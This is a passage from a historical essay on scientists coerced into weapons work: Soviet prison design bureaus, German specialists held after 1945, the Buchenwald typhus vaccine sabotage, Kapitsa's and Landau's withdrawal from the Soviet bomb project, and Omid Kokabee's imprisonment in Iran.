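Nuriev and Usmanova describe a cycle at the gunpowder plants that explains these cases better. A shortage of trained people led to accidents and missed targets, and the police blamed the managers and arrested them. The arrests made the shortage worse, so officials sent the same managers back to work as prisoners. After an explosion at the Kazan plant killed five workers in April 1937, the police arrested several of its leaders, including the technical director, Nikolai Putimtsev. By Nuriev and Usmanova's own dates, he took up that post in June, two months after the explosion. In 1941 he became the chief engineer of the prison bureau at the same plant.

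Officials probably arrested most of the weapons designers first and found a use for them afterwards. Once the bureaus existed, officials had a reason to make more arrests, but David-Fox leaves open how much this influenced them.

### Tupolev and Korolev

Andrei Tupolev was the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer when the police arrested him in October 1937 and accused him of sabotage and spying. He confessed. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned with him who later wrote the memoir *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*, says the interrogators did not beat Tupolev but made him stand for hours, which was hard on such a heavy man.

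In early 1939 the police moved Tupolev to Bolshevo, a holding centre outside Moscow where they were gathering arrested specialists, and asked him to list the engineers he needed. By Kerber's account, Tupolev feared that anyone he named would be arrested, so he listed people he believed were already in custody. Being on the list could save the life of an engineer felling trees in the far north. It also meant that prisoners owed their rescue to Tupolev, whose project they were now expected to finish.

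The police installed the team in Tupolev's former offices in Moscow. The aviation writer Glines, reviewing Kerber's memoir, describes 150 specialists who received their specifications from Stalin through Beria. Their overseers were policemen and Party members who knew nothing about aviation. The prisoners ate fairly well and had cigarettes, but they worked under constant threat of reprisal and never knew whether or when they would be released.

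Tupolev still had some room to argue. Kerber recalls that Beria wanted a four-engined dive bomber, but Tupolev thought this was a bad idea and pressed for a smaller, twin-engined aircraft. Stalin decided that the twin-engined one should come first. Tupolev was disputing the design rather than refusing the work, since he was offering to build a better bomber. Still, the episode shows that an imprisoned expert could reject a specification, at least when he had an alternative ready and his captors needed the result.

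A court sentenced Tupolev to 15 years in May 1940, when he had already been designing the plane later called the Tu-2 for more than a year. It first flew in January 1941. The government freed him that July, a few weeks after the German invasion, and he kept designing aircraft until his death in 1972.

Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, suffered much more before he reached the same bureau. Police arrested the 31-year-old rocket engineer in June 1938 and beat a confession out of him, and a court sentenced him to ten years. In 1939 he worked at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he developed scurvy and lost many of his teeth. Meanwhile, officials were reviewing his case after appeals by his mother and two famous pilots. In 1940 he received a new sentence of eight years and a place in Tupolev's bureau. Tupolev had supervised his diploma project and is often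 credited with asking for him.

By 1942 the state had kept Korolev away from rocket work for about four years and had used him as a miner for part of that time. That year he moved to another prison bureau, at an aircraft engine plant in Kazan, where prisoners were developing rocket engines to boost the Pe-2 bomber. He was released in 1944.

### Food, letters and release

The prison bureaus felt luxurious to prisoners who came from ordinary camps. V. N. Yavorsky, who had been pushing a wheelbarrow on a railway line to the Arctic when he was picked for Bureau 172, remembered the food there as better than a sanatorium's. Shevyrin points out that almost any decent food would have seemed that good to him, but the official rations were sometimes better than the guards'. Prisoners in the bureaus wore civilian clothes and did no hard labour.

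The writer Lev Kopelev, who was held in a bureau at Marfino in Moscow, thought the contrast was part of the method. In a passage that Lateral quotes, he describes how the police first beat a man until he feels he is nothing, then give him ten years in a place where people address him politely, feed him and let him sleep on a mattress with a sheet.

Officials also limited prisoners' contact with their families. Letters travelled slowly or disappeared, and prisoners could not write about their work. When Kallistov's wife and daughter asked about his sentence, a clerk told them he had been sent away "without the right of correspondence", which his wife knew usually meant that he had been shot. Two years later, a worker from the factory where he was imprisoned risked his life to bring them an album of pressed plants, in which they recognised Kallistov's handwriting and careful workmanship.

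Early release was the largest reward, and the state sometimes granted it. The authorities amnestied the Kazan team in August 1943, after it had finished a new rocket propellant, and gave Putimtsev a medal. At Perm, they freed David Galperin, cleared him of his conviction and decorated him on a single day that month. He later became chief engineer of the plant where he had been a prisoner. Tsirulnikov was freed in 1943 at the request of the armaments minister and became chief designer of the plant where he had been held. His conviction stood, however, and he could not go home to Leningrad. A secret police report for 1939–1944 lists him among 156 specialists the department had released.

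But the prisoners could not enforce any of this. Vladimir Shnegas, a powder chemist, had been the Kazan plant's first technical director. The police arrested him in 1929, put him to work at two other powder plants, arrested him again in 1937 and brought him back to Kazan as a prisoner in 1941. On 12 July 1943, according to his granddaughter, officials told the prisoners at lunch that the work was done and they would all be freed and rewarded. Shnegas, who was in his late sixties, collapsed and died almost at once, a month before the amnesty.

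Less prominent prisoners usually served their full terms, and often more. E. I. Briskin, former chief engineer of an aircraft engine factory, finished his ten-year term in 1950 and was then exiled indefinitely to Kazakhstan. Kallistov's term ended in 1947. He was barred from the major cities and took a job at a sickle factory, but the police arrested him again the next year and exiled him to Siberia. He returned to Moscow only after Stalin's death, having lost 17 years. When his daughter brought him the document that cleared him in 1955, he asked what it had all been for.

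A prisoner's knowledge could also delay his release. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* describes how an amnesty freed 2,292 of the prisoners who had built Arzamas-16, the secret town where Soviet scientists designed the atomic bomb. The interior ministry would not let them leave because they could have revealed its location. In December 1948 an order sent 2,000 of them to a special camp in the Magadan region, in the Soviet Far East. These men were builders, but the same reasoning applied to anyone who knew about weapons.

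It is much harder to say what happened to prisoners who refused, since neither Shevyrin nor Nuriev and Usmanova describe anyone who openly refused weapons work. The best-known prisoner to lose his place is the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who worked at Marfino on equipment for scrambling telephone calls until 1950, when officials sent him to a labour camp in Kazakhstan. In his novel *In the First Circle*, the character based on him turns down a transfer to code work and is sent back to the camps for it. Solzhenitsyn had fallen out with the Marfino management, but the novel is not a record of what either side said.

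The obvious penalty for refusing was a return to the camps, and men like Yavorsky and Korolev hardly needed to be told so. It would also explain why refusals are missing from the records, since a prisoner who refused when the police first selected him would have stayed in his camp, and his file might contain no record of the offer.

Prisoners in the propellant bureaus were supplying an army that was fighting a German invasion, and many may have wanted to help whatever they thought of Stalin. Shevyrin describes them as conscientious and even selfless, though he writes for a museum that commemorates them. Because they may have worked partly out of a wish to help, their behaviour can't show how well coercion alone would have worked.

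The state's behaviour suggests it did not believe the charges. It had convicted these men of sabotaging weapons and then asked them to design weapons. When prisoners from Bureau 172 went to test their guns at secret firing ranges, their guards lacked clearance and had to wait outside the fence.

### What the bureaus produced, and what the arrests cost

The imprisoned designers produced weapons that worked. Bureau 172 designed the M-42 anti-tank gun and helped modernise a 152-millimetre howitzer. In 1947 a group of ministers and commanders asked Stalin to reward its staff, crediting the bureau with 23 large projects in ten years. The artillery plant where it spent most of the war built 48,600 guns, a quarter of the national total, though free designers were responsible for some of them.

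The propellant chemists worked on powder for the Katyusha, a truck-mounted launcher that fired 16 rockets in about seven seconds. Its powder came from a single plant in Ukraine, which the Germans overran in 1941. The substitute available at Kazan burned unevenly and went out in the cold. By December 1941 the prisoners there had developed new grades that passed their tests, and the plant shipped a million rocket charges during the war. At Perm, Galperin and Aleksandr Bakaev replaced a scarce ingredient in the original powder, and their bureau's new continuous press let the plant make charges twice as fast. Bakaev had been in custody since 1930, with one short break.

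The bureaus' great success in aviation was the Pe-2 dive bomber. Factories built more than 11,000 of them. Its chief designer was Vladimir Petlyakov, who led his own team, though Glines credits the plane to Tupolev's group in the same prison. Lateral also cites a secret police report that listed 20 weapons projects from the bureaus. Twelve went into mass production, which Lateral calls an extraordinarily high share. The police had good reason to list their best projects, so the report is weak evidence of how often the bureaus failed.

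A trial at the Perm artillery plant allowed a rare direct comparison between prisoner and free designers. The plant had its own design bureau when the prisoners of Bureau 172 arrived, and each bureau submitted a 45-millimetre anti-tank gun. The prisoners' gun grouped its shots more tightly. But the free bureau was a weak competitor, and thirteen of its designers had complained that it had put no new gun into production since 1940.

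Secrecy also kept the two teams from helping each other. The head of the free bureau once spent three hours in Bureau 172 asking its deputy chief to agree to joint work. Tsirulnikov supported the proposal immediately, so the deputy chief sent him to another room and went on refusing.

Prison improved Soviet engineering only if the same people would have done less if they had been free, which is hard to believe of Tupolev. He designed nearly 100 types of aircraft, almost all as a free man, and designed nothing for more than a year after his arrest. Bakaev started working on rocket powders in 1928, before his arrest. A bureau under Beria probably got materials and factory time more easily than a civilian one, but the government could have given free designers the same priority.

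The bureaus could also recover only people who were still alive. Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, who had led the institute that developed the Katyusha's rockets, were shot in January 1938. The aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin was shot later that year. Nobody can measure what they would have built, but the arrests must have destroyed much more than the bureaus saved, because the bureaus gave the country few skills it had not had before the arrests.

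### German specialists after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet government took German scientists east for its nuclear project and treated the most useful of them far better than its own prisoners. Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who had directed research at the Auer company in Berlin, knew how to make very pure uranium metal. He was born in St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. From 1945 he ran uranium production at a plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow.

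Riehl could not leave, but he had his family with him and drew a high salary. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour and gave him a Stalin Prize and a country house. He later called his memoir *Ten Years in a Golden Cage*. Soviet officials kept him away from secret work in his last years there, so that what he knew would be out of date before they let him go home in 1955.

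For part of that time he worked at Laboratory B, a closed site in the Urals that the interior ministry set up in 1946 to study radioactive materials and their effects on living things. Several kinds of captive worked there. At least ten of the Germans were classed as prisoners of war. The Russian geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who headed one of the laboratory's two divisions, had come from a labour camp. Officials had lost track of him in the camps, and he was close to death when they found him. Hunger had badly damaged his eyesight.

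The treatment of Riehl and Timofeev-Ressovsky depended more on who had custody of them than on how valuable they were. The officials in charge of the bomb needed Riehl's uranium from the start, so they protected him. The police had locked up Timofeev-Ressovsky as a traitor for staying in Berlin through the war before anyone with a use for him reached him.

### Buchenwald: a vaccine that did not work

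The SS, which ran the Nazi concentration camps, also staffed a laboratory with prisoners. In 1943 it opened a unit in Block 50 at Buchenwald, near Weimar, to make typhus vaccine for its troops. Typhus, which is spread by lice, seriously threatened soldiers on the eastern front. Erwin Ding, later Ding-Schuler, directed the unit. He was an ambitious SS doctor with little training in bacteriology. He also ran Block 46, where the SS tested vaccines by infecting prisoners with typhus, killing more than 150 of them.

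The prisoners in Block 50 had warm rooms and somewhat better food, but they could expect to be killed if the SS caught them sabotaging the vaccine. Marian Ciepielowski, a Polish physician, ran production, and the Austrian journalist Eugen Kogon worked as Ding's clerk. Ludwik Fleck, a Jewish bacteriologist from Lwów, joined them from Auschwitz around the beginning of 1944. He had made a typhus vaccine in the Lwów ghetto from the urine of patients. He had also written a book, little read at the time, about how groups of scientists come to agree on what counts as a fact.

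To make the vaccine, the team infected rabbits, removed their lungs and killed the typhus germs in the tissue. Someone had to confirm under a microscope that the germs were there. In his 1946 essay *Problems of the Science of Science*, Fleck described how a group of non-specialists working from textbooks had persuaded one another that they could see the germs, when they were looking at something else. At first they did not know that their vaccine was useless.

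According to the survivors, the team first made the useless vaccine by mistake, then kept making it for the SS as deliberate sabotage once they understood the error. They also secretly made a small amount of effective vaccine for fellow prisoners. The usual figures are about 600 litres of the useless vaccine and six litres of the effective one. This was an unusually complete case of minimal compliance, since the prisoners delivered large quantities on time and left out only the ingredient needed to make the vaccine work.

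Kogon explained at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors in 1947 that Ding never noticed because he could not follow the bacteriology and relied on what the prisoners told him. Ding was content as long as he could send 30 or 40 litres at a time to Berlin. When a batch had to be tested, the prisoners could supply the good vaccine. Other SS men kept away from the block for fear of catching typhus. Ding had also staked his reputation on the product, so he had little to gain from looking closely.

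The vaccine's failure would have been hard to see at the front too. Even a good typhus vaccine of that period mostly made the illness milder, so a vaccinated soldier could fall ill even if his batch was good. Soviet officials could check their prisoners' work much more easily, because they could test whether a gun hit its target and compare it with a rival bureau's gun. Soviet prisoners could also hope that success would free them, whereas Fleck and Ciepielowski would have gained nothing from a better vaccine, which would only have kept SS troops healthier.

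The evidence for this comes almost entirely from the prisoners, who had reason to call a failure deliberate. Eva Hedfors challenged the accepted picture of Fleck and his part in the camp research in *Medical Ethics in the Wake of the Holocaust* (2007). Olga Amsterdamska and other scholars rejected her argument the next year in *Medical Science in the Light of a Flawed Study of the Holocaust*.

Fleck's own essay fits poorly with the simplest version of the story, because it describes an honest error and how groups deceive themselves. But it also supports the claim that the vaccine was bad, without making anyone look heroic. Kogon's separate testimony describes deliberate deception. Most likely, the team first fooled itself and later fooled Ding, which would reconcile the two accounts.

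It is less clear who knew the secret and when they learned it. Ciepielowski must have known, since he controlled production, and Kogon said that he himself knew too. Others in the block may have believed for months that they were making a real vaccine, which would have helped protect the secret if the SS had questioned them. Nobody recorded how many soldiers caught typhus after receiving the useless vaccine, so its effect on the SS is unknown.

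## Kapitsa and Landau: withdrawal from the Soviet bomb project

In 1945 Pyotr Kapitsa was a decorated physicist with his own institute and a seat on the committee that ran the Soviet atomic bomb project. That autumn he twice asked Stalin to let him leave the committee, and Stalin agreed. Eight months later Kapitsa lost his institute. He never worked in a prison design bureau, but until after Stalin's death he did his research in a makeshift laboratory at his country house. His letters, which his former assistant Pavel Rubinin published in Moscow in 1989, make it hard to believe the story told in the West that he refused on moral grounds to build the bomb.

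### Kept in Moscow

Kapitsa worked under Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge from 1921 to 1934. He remained a Soviet citizen and from 1926 went home almost every year. At the end of his visit in September 1934, officials told him that he could not go back to England. They may have been reacting to the Soviet physicist George Gamow's recent decision to stay abroad, according to *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991), the main archival study of the case. Kapitsa himself suspected that the government also wanted his skills in case of war.

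Secret police agents openly followed Kapitsa. *Возвращение П.Л. Капицы в СССР* (Fradkin, 2025) includes some of their reports. According to the historian David Joravsky, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1985, one official remarked that it would be a pity if such a good scientist were shot, which Kapitsa thought sounded "a bit old fashioned". When the deputy premier V. I. Mezhlauk told him that he must obey the country's rulers, Kapitsa answered that Beethoven could conduct an orchestra by order but would hardly write a good symphony that way. He also refused to tell the Soviet press that he had stayed by choice. In December 1934 the government founded the Institute of Physical Problems for him, and it later bought copies of his Cambridge equipment, but he could not resume research until the autumn of 1936.

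By then he had begun writing letters of complaint to the country's leaders. Forty-five of his letters to Stalin survive. In April 1936 he told Mezhlauk that the government had behaved like someone who steals a neighbour's violin and then uses it to hammer nails. Kozhevnikov suggests that officials put up with his complaints partly because they thought of him as a foreigner who had never learned Soviet manners. He limited his criticism to science and how the state managed it, and did not attack the political system.

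### On Beria's committee

In August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb and put Lavrenty Beria in charge. Beria's nine-member committee included only two scientists: Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. Kapitsa's standing was at its height. He had invented a cheaper way of making oxygen, which industry needed for welding and explosives, and headed the government department responsible for it. His new plant near Moscow produced about a sixth of the country's liquid oxygen.

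Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria started over oxygen production. M. K. Sukov, an official who had lost out to Kapitsa, wrote to Stalin accusing Kapitsa of acting like a monopolist. Beria quoted the letter at a government meeting and proposed making Sukov Kapitsa's deputy. On 3 October Kapitsa complained to Stalin. He wrote that a patriarch had once stood beside the emperor, that the state would sooner or later have to give scientists that rank, and that it was time for "comrades of Comrade Beria's type" to learn respect for them. Since he could not yet be a patriarch, he said, he would rather be a monk, and he asked to leave the bomb project.

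Stalin did not answer, so Kapitsa wrote again on 25 November. Much of the second letter is advice on how to build the bomb. He thought the project was unimaginatively following the American route instead of looking for a quicker and cheaper one. He wanted a single plan under a single commander, and a rule that administrators' orders needed a scientist's signature. He wrote that Beria was a conductor who waved the baton but did not understand the score. Kapitsa felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way", and he asked "very insistently" to be released. In a postscript he asked Stalin to let Beria see the letter.

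Stalin showed it to Beria, and in December he released Kapitsa from the committee and its technical council.

### How he lost the institute

At first Kapitsa seemed to suffer no consequences for withdrawing, since he kept both his institute and the oxygen department. But Kurchatov's notes of a January 1946 meeting with Stalin, at which Molotov and Beria were present, record a question about how useful Kapitsa's work was, and doubts about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the Motherland.

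That April Stalin wrote to Kapitsa for the only time. The letter was friendly and mentioned that they might meet. The historian David Holloway, reviewing the published letters in The New York Review of Books in 1990, wrote that this prospect disturbed Beria, who asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa. Stalin reportedly answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him."

Kapitsa's removal took four months. A commission examined his latest oxygen machine in April and found only slight defects. In May the government told the commission to review all his oxygen work and added two ministers and three engineers, whom Kapitsa regarded as his scientific opponents. A month later the enlarged commission reported that German equipment was much more economical. In August Stalin signed a decree dismissing Kapitsa from the institute, on the grounds that he had failed to carry out orders on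 oxygen production and had ignored foreign innovations. Sukov took over the oxygen department.

Kapitsa's Moscow home stood on the institute's grounds, so he moved to his dacha outside the city. Joravsky and others call his time there house arrest, and according to Nuremberg.media, Beria had all the furniture taken out of the dacha. The arrest can't have been strict, because Kapitsa held a chair at Moscow University until May 1947 and another from that September until January 1950. He apparently lost the second for staying away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. In PBS's *Sergei Kapitsa*, his son Sergei recalled having to leave aerodynamics for magnetism because of the pressure on his father, and having to do his doctoral research twice.

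Kapitsa wrote to the new leadership within weeks of Beria's arrest in the summer of 1953. The Academy of Sciences gave his dacha laboratory official status that August, and he got his institute back in January 1955. He could not travel to the West until 1965.

### Why he left

Soon after Stalin's death, newspapers were printing the story that Kapitsa had refused on moral grounds to work on the bomb. JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa Famed Jewish Scientist Reported Now Free in Russia* cited a New York Times report that he had been under house arrest since 1946 for refusing to work on nuclear weapons. Holloway traces the story to Beria, who read the November letter and then spread a rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. Beria meant this as an accusation, but some readers in the West took it as evidence of a moral stand.

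Kapitsa himself denied that he withdrew because he opposed the bomb. At a Pugwash disarmament conference, he told the American physicist Herbert York, "Since your country had the bomb, my country would have to have it too." By this account, he withdrew because the project's administrators had assigned his institute an inappropriate part of the work.

Historians who have used the letters also reject the idea that Kapitsa left for moral reasons, though they disagree about how much he wanted to leave. Holloway thinks he objected to Beria's heavy-handed management and to copying the Americans. Kozhevnikov suspects that the requests to resign were partly rhetoric, and that Kapitsa was telling Stalin he could run the project better. He points to Kapitsa's demand that leaders be chosen for their past accomplishments, a common criticism of Kurchatov, who had not been considered a top physicist before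 his appointment. A similar complaint had worked in 1943, when Kapitsa told Molotov that he was a mule driver without a stick, and the government then created the oxygen department and put him in charge of it. Still, he asked to leave the bomb project twice in eight weeks, and he must have known that Stalin might agree. He was probably willing to stay on his own terms but preferred leaving to staying on Beria's.

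The one good argument for the moral version is that nobody in Pyotr Kapitsa's position would have told Stalin in writing that the bomb was wrong. E. L. Kapitsa and Rubinin (1994), who edited a memorial volume about him, describe him as fearless on behalf of science but cautious, calculating and cunning in his dealings with those in power. The absence of a moral objection from his letters therefore proves little, and his conduct is better evidence. While in disgrace, he worked on energy beams to stop aircraft and missiles, and tried to interest Stalin and Malenkov in the military value of his research. He could have worked on these defensive weapons and still objected to the bomb, but if he did object, it is hard to see why he told York that his country needed one.

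Kapitsa did refuse military work later, under Khrushchev. If Khrushchev's memoirs are right, Kapitsa again objected to the conditions of the work, arguing that a scientist needs to publish and that military secrecy would prevent it.

Kapitsa's letters indicate that he withdrew because he could not get the authority he wanted, while assuring Stalin that he wanted the bomb built faster. His survival is therefore very weak evidence of what would have happened to a physicist who told Stalin that the bomb was wrong. If Kapitsa had refused on moral grounds and lost his job but not his life or freedom, other Soviet scientists could perhaps have done the same, and their failure to try would look more like a choice.

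It is also unclear how much of Kapitsa's punishment was for withdrawing. He lost his institute after months of open conflict with Beria, and his enemies in the oxygen industry would have attacked him anyway. His son told PBS that Kapitsa and Beria "were rivals".

Kapitsa's absence did not obviously harm the project. Its scientists followed the American design he had wanted to improve on and tested a bomb in August 1949, less than four years after he left.

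### What protected him

Kapitsa's fame abroad helped him most in the 1930s. Rutherford, Paul Dirac and other scientists pressed Moscow to release him. They failed, but Soviet officials had to keep him reasonably content if they wanted Cambridge to sell them his equipment. Fame did not protect the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who was also known around the world and died in a Soviet prison in 1943.

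Kapitsa's work on oxygen production protected him for as long as the government believed it needed his method, which may explain why his enemies attacked the method first. Once a commission had declared German machines better, dismissing him no longer looked like a loss to industry. Kapitsa wrote to the leadership to point out that Western firms were meanwhile developing equipment based on his ideas. The government formally withdrew the commission's findings in 1958.

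Kapitsa's access to Stalin was unusual, though the two never met. In 1950 Malenkov told him that Stalin read Kapitsa's letters to Malenkov as well as those addressed to Stalin himself. Holloway suggests that Stalin may have been flattered by letters from a famous scientist who was both outspoken and complimentary, and that he may have spared Kapitsa to show Beria who was in charge. If so, Kapitsa's life depended on a rivalry he could not control, and Stalin could have withdrawn his protection at any time. The reported exchange about the arrest is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the letters.

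Less powerful people helped Kapitsa too. Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and the president of the Academy of Sciences, carried out the order to dismiss him, but a year later privately asked another institute to hire him. In 1949 the organisers of a planned meeting against "cosmopolitan" physicists listed Kapitsa among their targets. The meeting never took place, probably because Kurchatov intervened.

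### Landau: working until it was safe to stop

Kapitsa could also protect others. The secret police arrested Lev Landau, the leading theorist at his institute, in April 1938. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day, calling Landau one of the country's two best theoretical physicists. He added that Landau was a bully and a tease who had made many enemies, which gave Stalin an innocent explanation for any denunciations. A year later Kapitsa told Molotov that he needed Landau to explain his discoveries about liquid helium. The police asked Kapitsa to write to Beria vouching for Landau's behaviour, and then let Landau go.

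Landau later worked on the bomb. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study based on the project's archives, credits him with an important contribution to reactor theory and to the calculations for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. His group received the data for the first hydrogen bomb on one sheet of graph paper, handwritten on both sides because typists were not trusted with the data.

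Landau did not want to do weapons work, according to a KGB report of December 1957 that drew on informers and hidden microphones. An unverified translation of the report appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017). In 1952 he had decided to do as little as possible. He said that a reasonable person should stay away from nuclear work, but that "every refusal" had to be made very carefully. In January 1953 he told a friend that he would do only pure science if it were not for "Clause 5", the line in his passport that recorded him as Jewish. Secret work gave him some influence. That month the Soviet press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder the country's leaders. Landau had already spent a year in prison, and he seems to have regarded weapons work as protection.

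Landau evidently meant to do only the minimum required of him, but he probably held back nothing that mattered. A theorist of his ability could give the project what it needed without doing his best. The same KGB report accepts that he carried out specific tasks in good faith, and the archival study rates his contribution highly. By 1952 the Soviet Union had also had the atomic bomb for three years.

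After Stalin's death, Landau could refuse more openly. In March 1955 the minister in charge of nuclear weapons summoned him and the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg to discuss new secret work. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him to be involved. The minister was friendly, and Landau quickly persuaded the officials that he should not take part. They suggested that he occasionally discuss such work with them. He felt unable to say no, but told an informer that no such talks would happen.

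According to the KGB, Landau also wanted to be free of secret work so that he could travel abroad, but he did not get permission. In May 1957 he told a visiting American physicist, Victor Weisskopf, that Igor Tamm had done calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs and that he had too, to a lesser extent. Under Stalin he could have been killed for saying this, but in 1957 it was recorded in a paragraph of a report to the Central Committee.

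### Sakharov's transfer

Tamm had joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948, when Kurchatov asked him to assemble a team to check other scientists' calculations. He chose his most talented students, including Ginzburg and Andrei Sakharov, according to PBS. Sakharov rejected the existing design and within months proposed a better one, the "Layer Cake". The state then sent him to the secret weapons town of Arzamas-16, where he arrived in March 1950, a move the biography at sakharov.space calls a transfer for permanent work.

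He would have found it very hard to refuse. He was 28, almost unknown outside the project, and had no correspondence with Stalin to rely on. His own idea had also made him one of the few people the project could not easily replace, so officials had a reason to keep him, and he had little power to bargain.

By 1980 the government had exiled Sakharov from Moscow for his political dissent. Kapitsa, then 86, did not share Sakharov's politics, but he wrote to the head of the KGB on his behalf. He argued, much as he had for Landau, that the state should treat people of great talent differently and let Sakharov continue his research.

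## Scientists detained in Iran, Russia and China since 2010

In September 2013, the American Physical Society awarded its Andrei Sakharov Prize to Omid Kokabee, an Iranian laser physicist serving ten years in Tehran's Evin Prison. VOA reported that the society praised him for refusing to work on projects "that he deemed harmful to humanity". Kokabee says Iran jailed him for turning down military work, which makes him the closest recent parallel to Hussain al-Shahristani in Iraq.

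Russia has imprisoned three hypersonic flight specialists who had done the research their government wanted. It has also pressed the staff of an occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant to sign contracts with its own nuclear company. China is holding an American seismologist, and his supporters suspect it wants his knowledge of nuclear tests.

### The offers Kokabee turned down

Kokabee earned his first degree in Tehran, studied lasers in Barcelona and moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2010 for his doctorate. Physics Today's *Iranian researcher says he was jailed for refusing to work* (2013) reports that in the spring of 2013 the journal Nature obtained two letters he had written in prison, one open and one private. The letters describe repeated offers of military and intelligence work since 2005.

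The first approaches to Kokabee were inducements. By his account, Malek Ashtar University, which belongs to the defence ministry, invited him to its research centre in Isfahan. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran offered to pay for a doctorate, and the Defense Industries Organization invited him to propose projects. *Omid Kokabee, UT physicist imprisoned in Iran, releases public letter* (Long, 2013) reported that in 2006 he received a request to develop a powerful carbon dioxide laser for isotope separation. A laser tuned to exactly the right wavelength can excite only the molecules that contain uranium-235, which makes it possible to separate them from the rest.

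Kokabee says he refused every offer. He seems to have faced no reprisals for more than five years, during which he studied in Spain and Texas and made several trips home. Ellen Huchinson, a fellow student in Texas, told VOA that the nuclear agency approached him again during a visit in December 2010 and that he refused again. On 30 January 2011, officers arrested him at Tehran's airport as he was leaving.

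Once Kokabee was in prison, the offers became part of the coercion. He spent more than a month in solitary confinement, and interrogators kept him blindfolded and facing a wall for hours, according to his mother, Safar Bibi Haghnazari, in the Abdorrahman Boroumand Center interview *Omid Kokabee's Mother* (2013). She said that before his first court date, in October 2011, officials held three rounds of talks with him and promised to drop the case if he cooperated. The terms were apparently explicit, whereas Iraq's intelligence chief never told Jafar Dhia Jafar what would get him released. Kokabee wrote that a man claiming to represent the National Elites Foundation, which supports talented Iranians, visited him in prison, and that officials went to see his family in their home town.

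Haghnazari gave mostly practical reasons for her son's refusals. He wanted to finish his training abroad, and secret work at home would have put that at risk. She added that he did not want to work in the military and security sectors. These reasons are less lofty than those in the prize citation, but she was speaking publicly while he was in an Iranian prison, and it would have been dangerous to say that he thought the state's projects harmed humanity. Pyotr Kapitsa's letters to Stalin are hard to interpret for the same reason.

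### The official charge

Iran initially accused Kokabee of leaking its nuclear secrets to the United States, according to APS (2011). In May 2012 a court tried him alongside about a dozen men accused of spying for Israel or the United States. It sentenced him to ten years in prison for communicating with a hostile government. A second charge concerned illegal earnings, which his friends took to mean his university stipend. Kokabee offered no defence at the trial. He said he had not been allowed to speak to his lawyer and that interrogators had used threats to make him write a confession.

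On 11 October 2014 Iran's Supreme Court rejected the basis for Kokabee's conviction, in a ruling quoted at length in the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran's *Supreme Court Rejects Legality of Kokabee's Sentencing*. The judges cited Iran's foreign ministry in finding that no country was in a state of hostility towards Iran, so the charge made no sense. They accepted that Kokabee had no access to secrets, and noted that discussing science at conferences and accepting academic awards were not crimes. The case against him rested only on confessions he had since denied.

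The Supreme Court sent the case to an appeals court in Tehran, which upheld the full ten-year sentence anyway. Hadi Ghaemi, director of the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran, called this "an unprecedented dismissal of a Supreme Court ruling" in the campaign's *Young Scientist’s Ten-Year Sentence Upheld despite Supreme Court’s Rejection*.

### What can be corroborated

The Supreme Court ruling is the best independent evidence in the case because it comes from judges of the state that was holding him. It makes the official reason for his imprisonment very hard to believe, but it does not establish the real reason, and the published passages do not mention any offer of military work.

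All the evidence for the offers seems to come from Kokabee. Huchinson was in Texas, and Kokabee's mother cited what he had told the family. She could perhaps have confirmed the officials' visit to their home herself, but when her interviewer asked about pressure on the family, she said only that her son kept warning them not to contact anyone about his case. She also said that the 2005 invitation was to manage an atomic project, which is surprising because he was only about 23.

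The technical part of his story is plausible. Carbon dioxide lasers are standard in laser enrichment research, and Iran had secretly experimented with the method until 2003. In February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran could enrich uranium with lasers but did not plan to.

The timing suggests that his refusals were not the only reason for his arrest. He had been turning down offers since 2005, but Iran arrested him only after he had spent a semester in the United States. Bombs had killed two Iranian physicists in Tehran in 2010, and the security services were looking for foreign agents. Amnesty International considered him a prisoner of conscience, jailed solely for refusing military work and on spurious charges. However, Amnesty International USA's *Renowned physicist in danger of dying if returned to prison in Iran* also says that studying abroad had made him a target.

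The security services may have arrested Kokabee as a suspected spy and then realised that they could offer to drop the case in return for his work. If so, he gave up a chance to avoid trial when he refused in prison, whether or not his earlier refusals contributed to his arrest. Something similar happened to Shahristani, whom one Iraqi service jailed over politics and religion before another asked him to build a bomb.

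### Illness and release

Kokabee kept working in prison as far as he could. He taught his cellmates physics and languages, and in a paper he put online in March 2014, he gave his address as Ward 350 of Evin Prison.

His mother told Ayatollah Khamenei in a letter that by the autumn of 2015 he had passed kidney stones four times without treatment and lost four teeth. She wrote that the authorities were refusing him treatment outside prison although the prison doctor had recommended it. The International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran reproduced the letter in *Mother of Imprisoned Physicist Writes Letter to Khamenei Pleading for His Freedom*. On 20 April 2016 surgeons removed his right kidney after finding a cancerous tumour, according to Physics Today's *Iran releases physicist after five year imprisonment*.

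A judge granted him medical leave that May, after his friends posted bail of 5 billion rials (about $165,000). The leave had to be renewed every two weeks. On 29 August his lawyer announced that he had been paroled, according to Scientific American's *Iran Releases Physicist after 5 Years in Jail*. The judiciary could still send him back to prison, but sources in Iran said he would be free to leave the country. Under Iranian law he had been eligible for parole since around the middle of 2014, when he had served a third of his sentence.

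### The Novosibirsk hypersonics scientists

Agreeing to do military work might not have kept Kokabee safe. Three Russian scientists did weapons-related work for decades and still went to prison.

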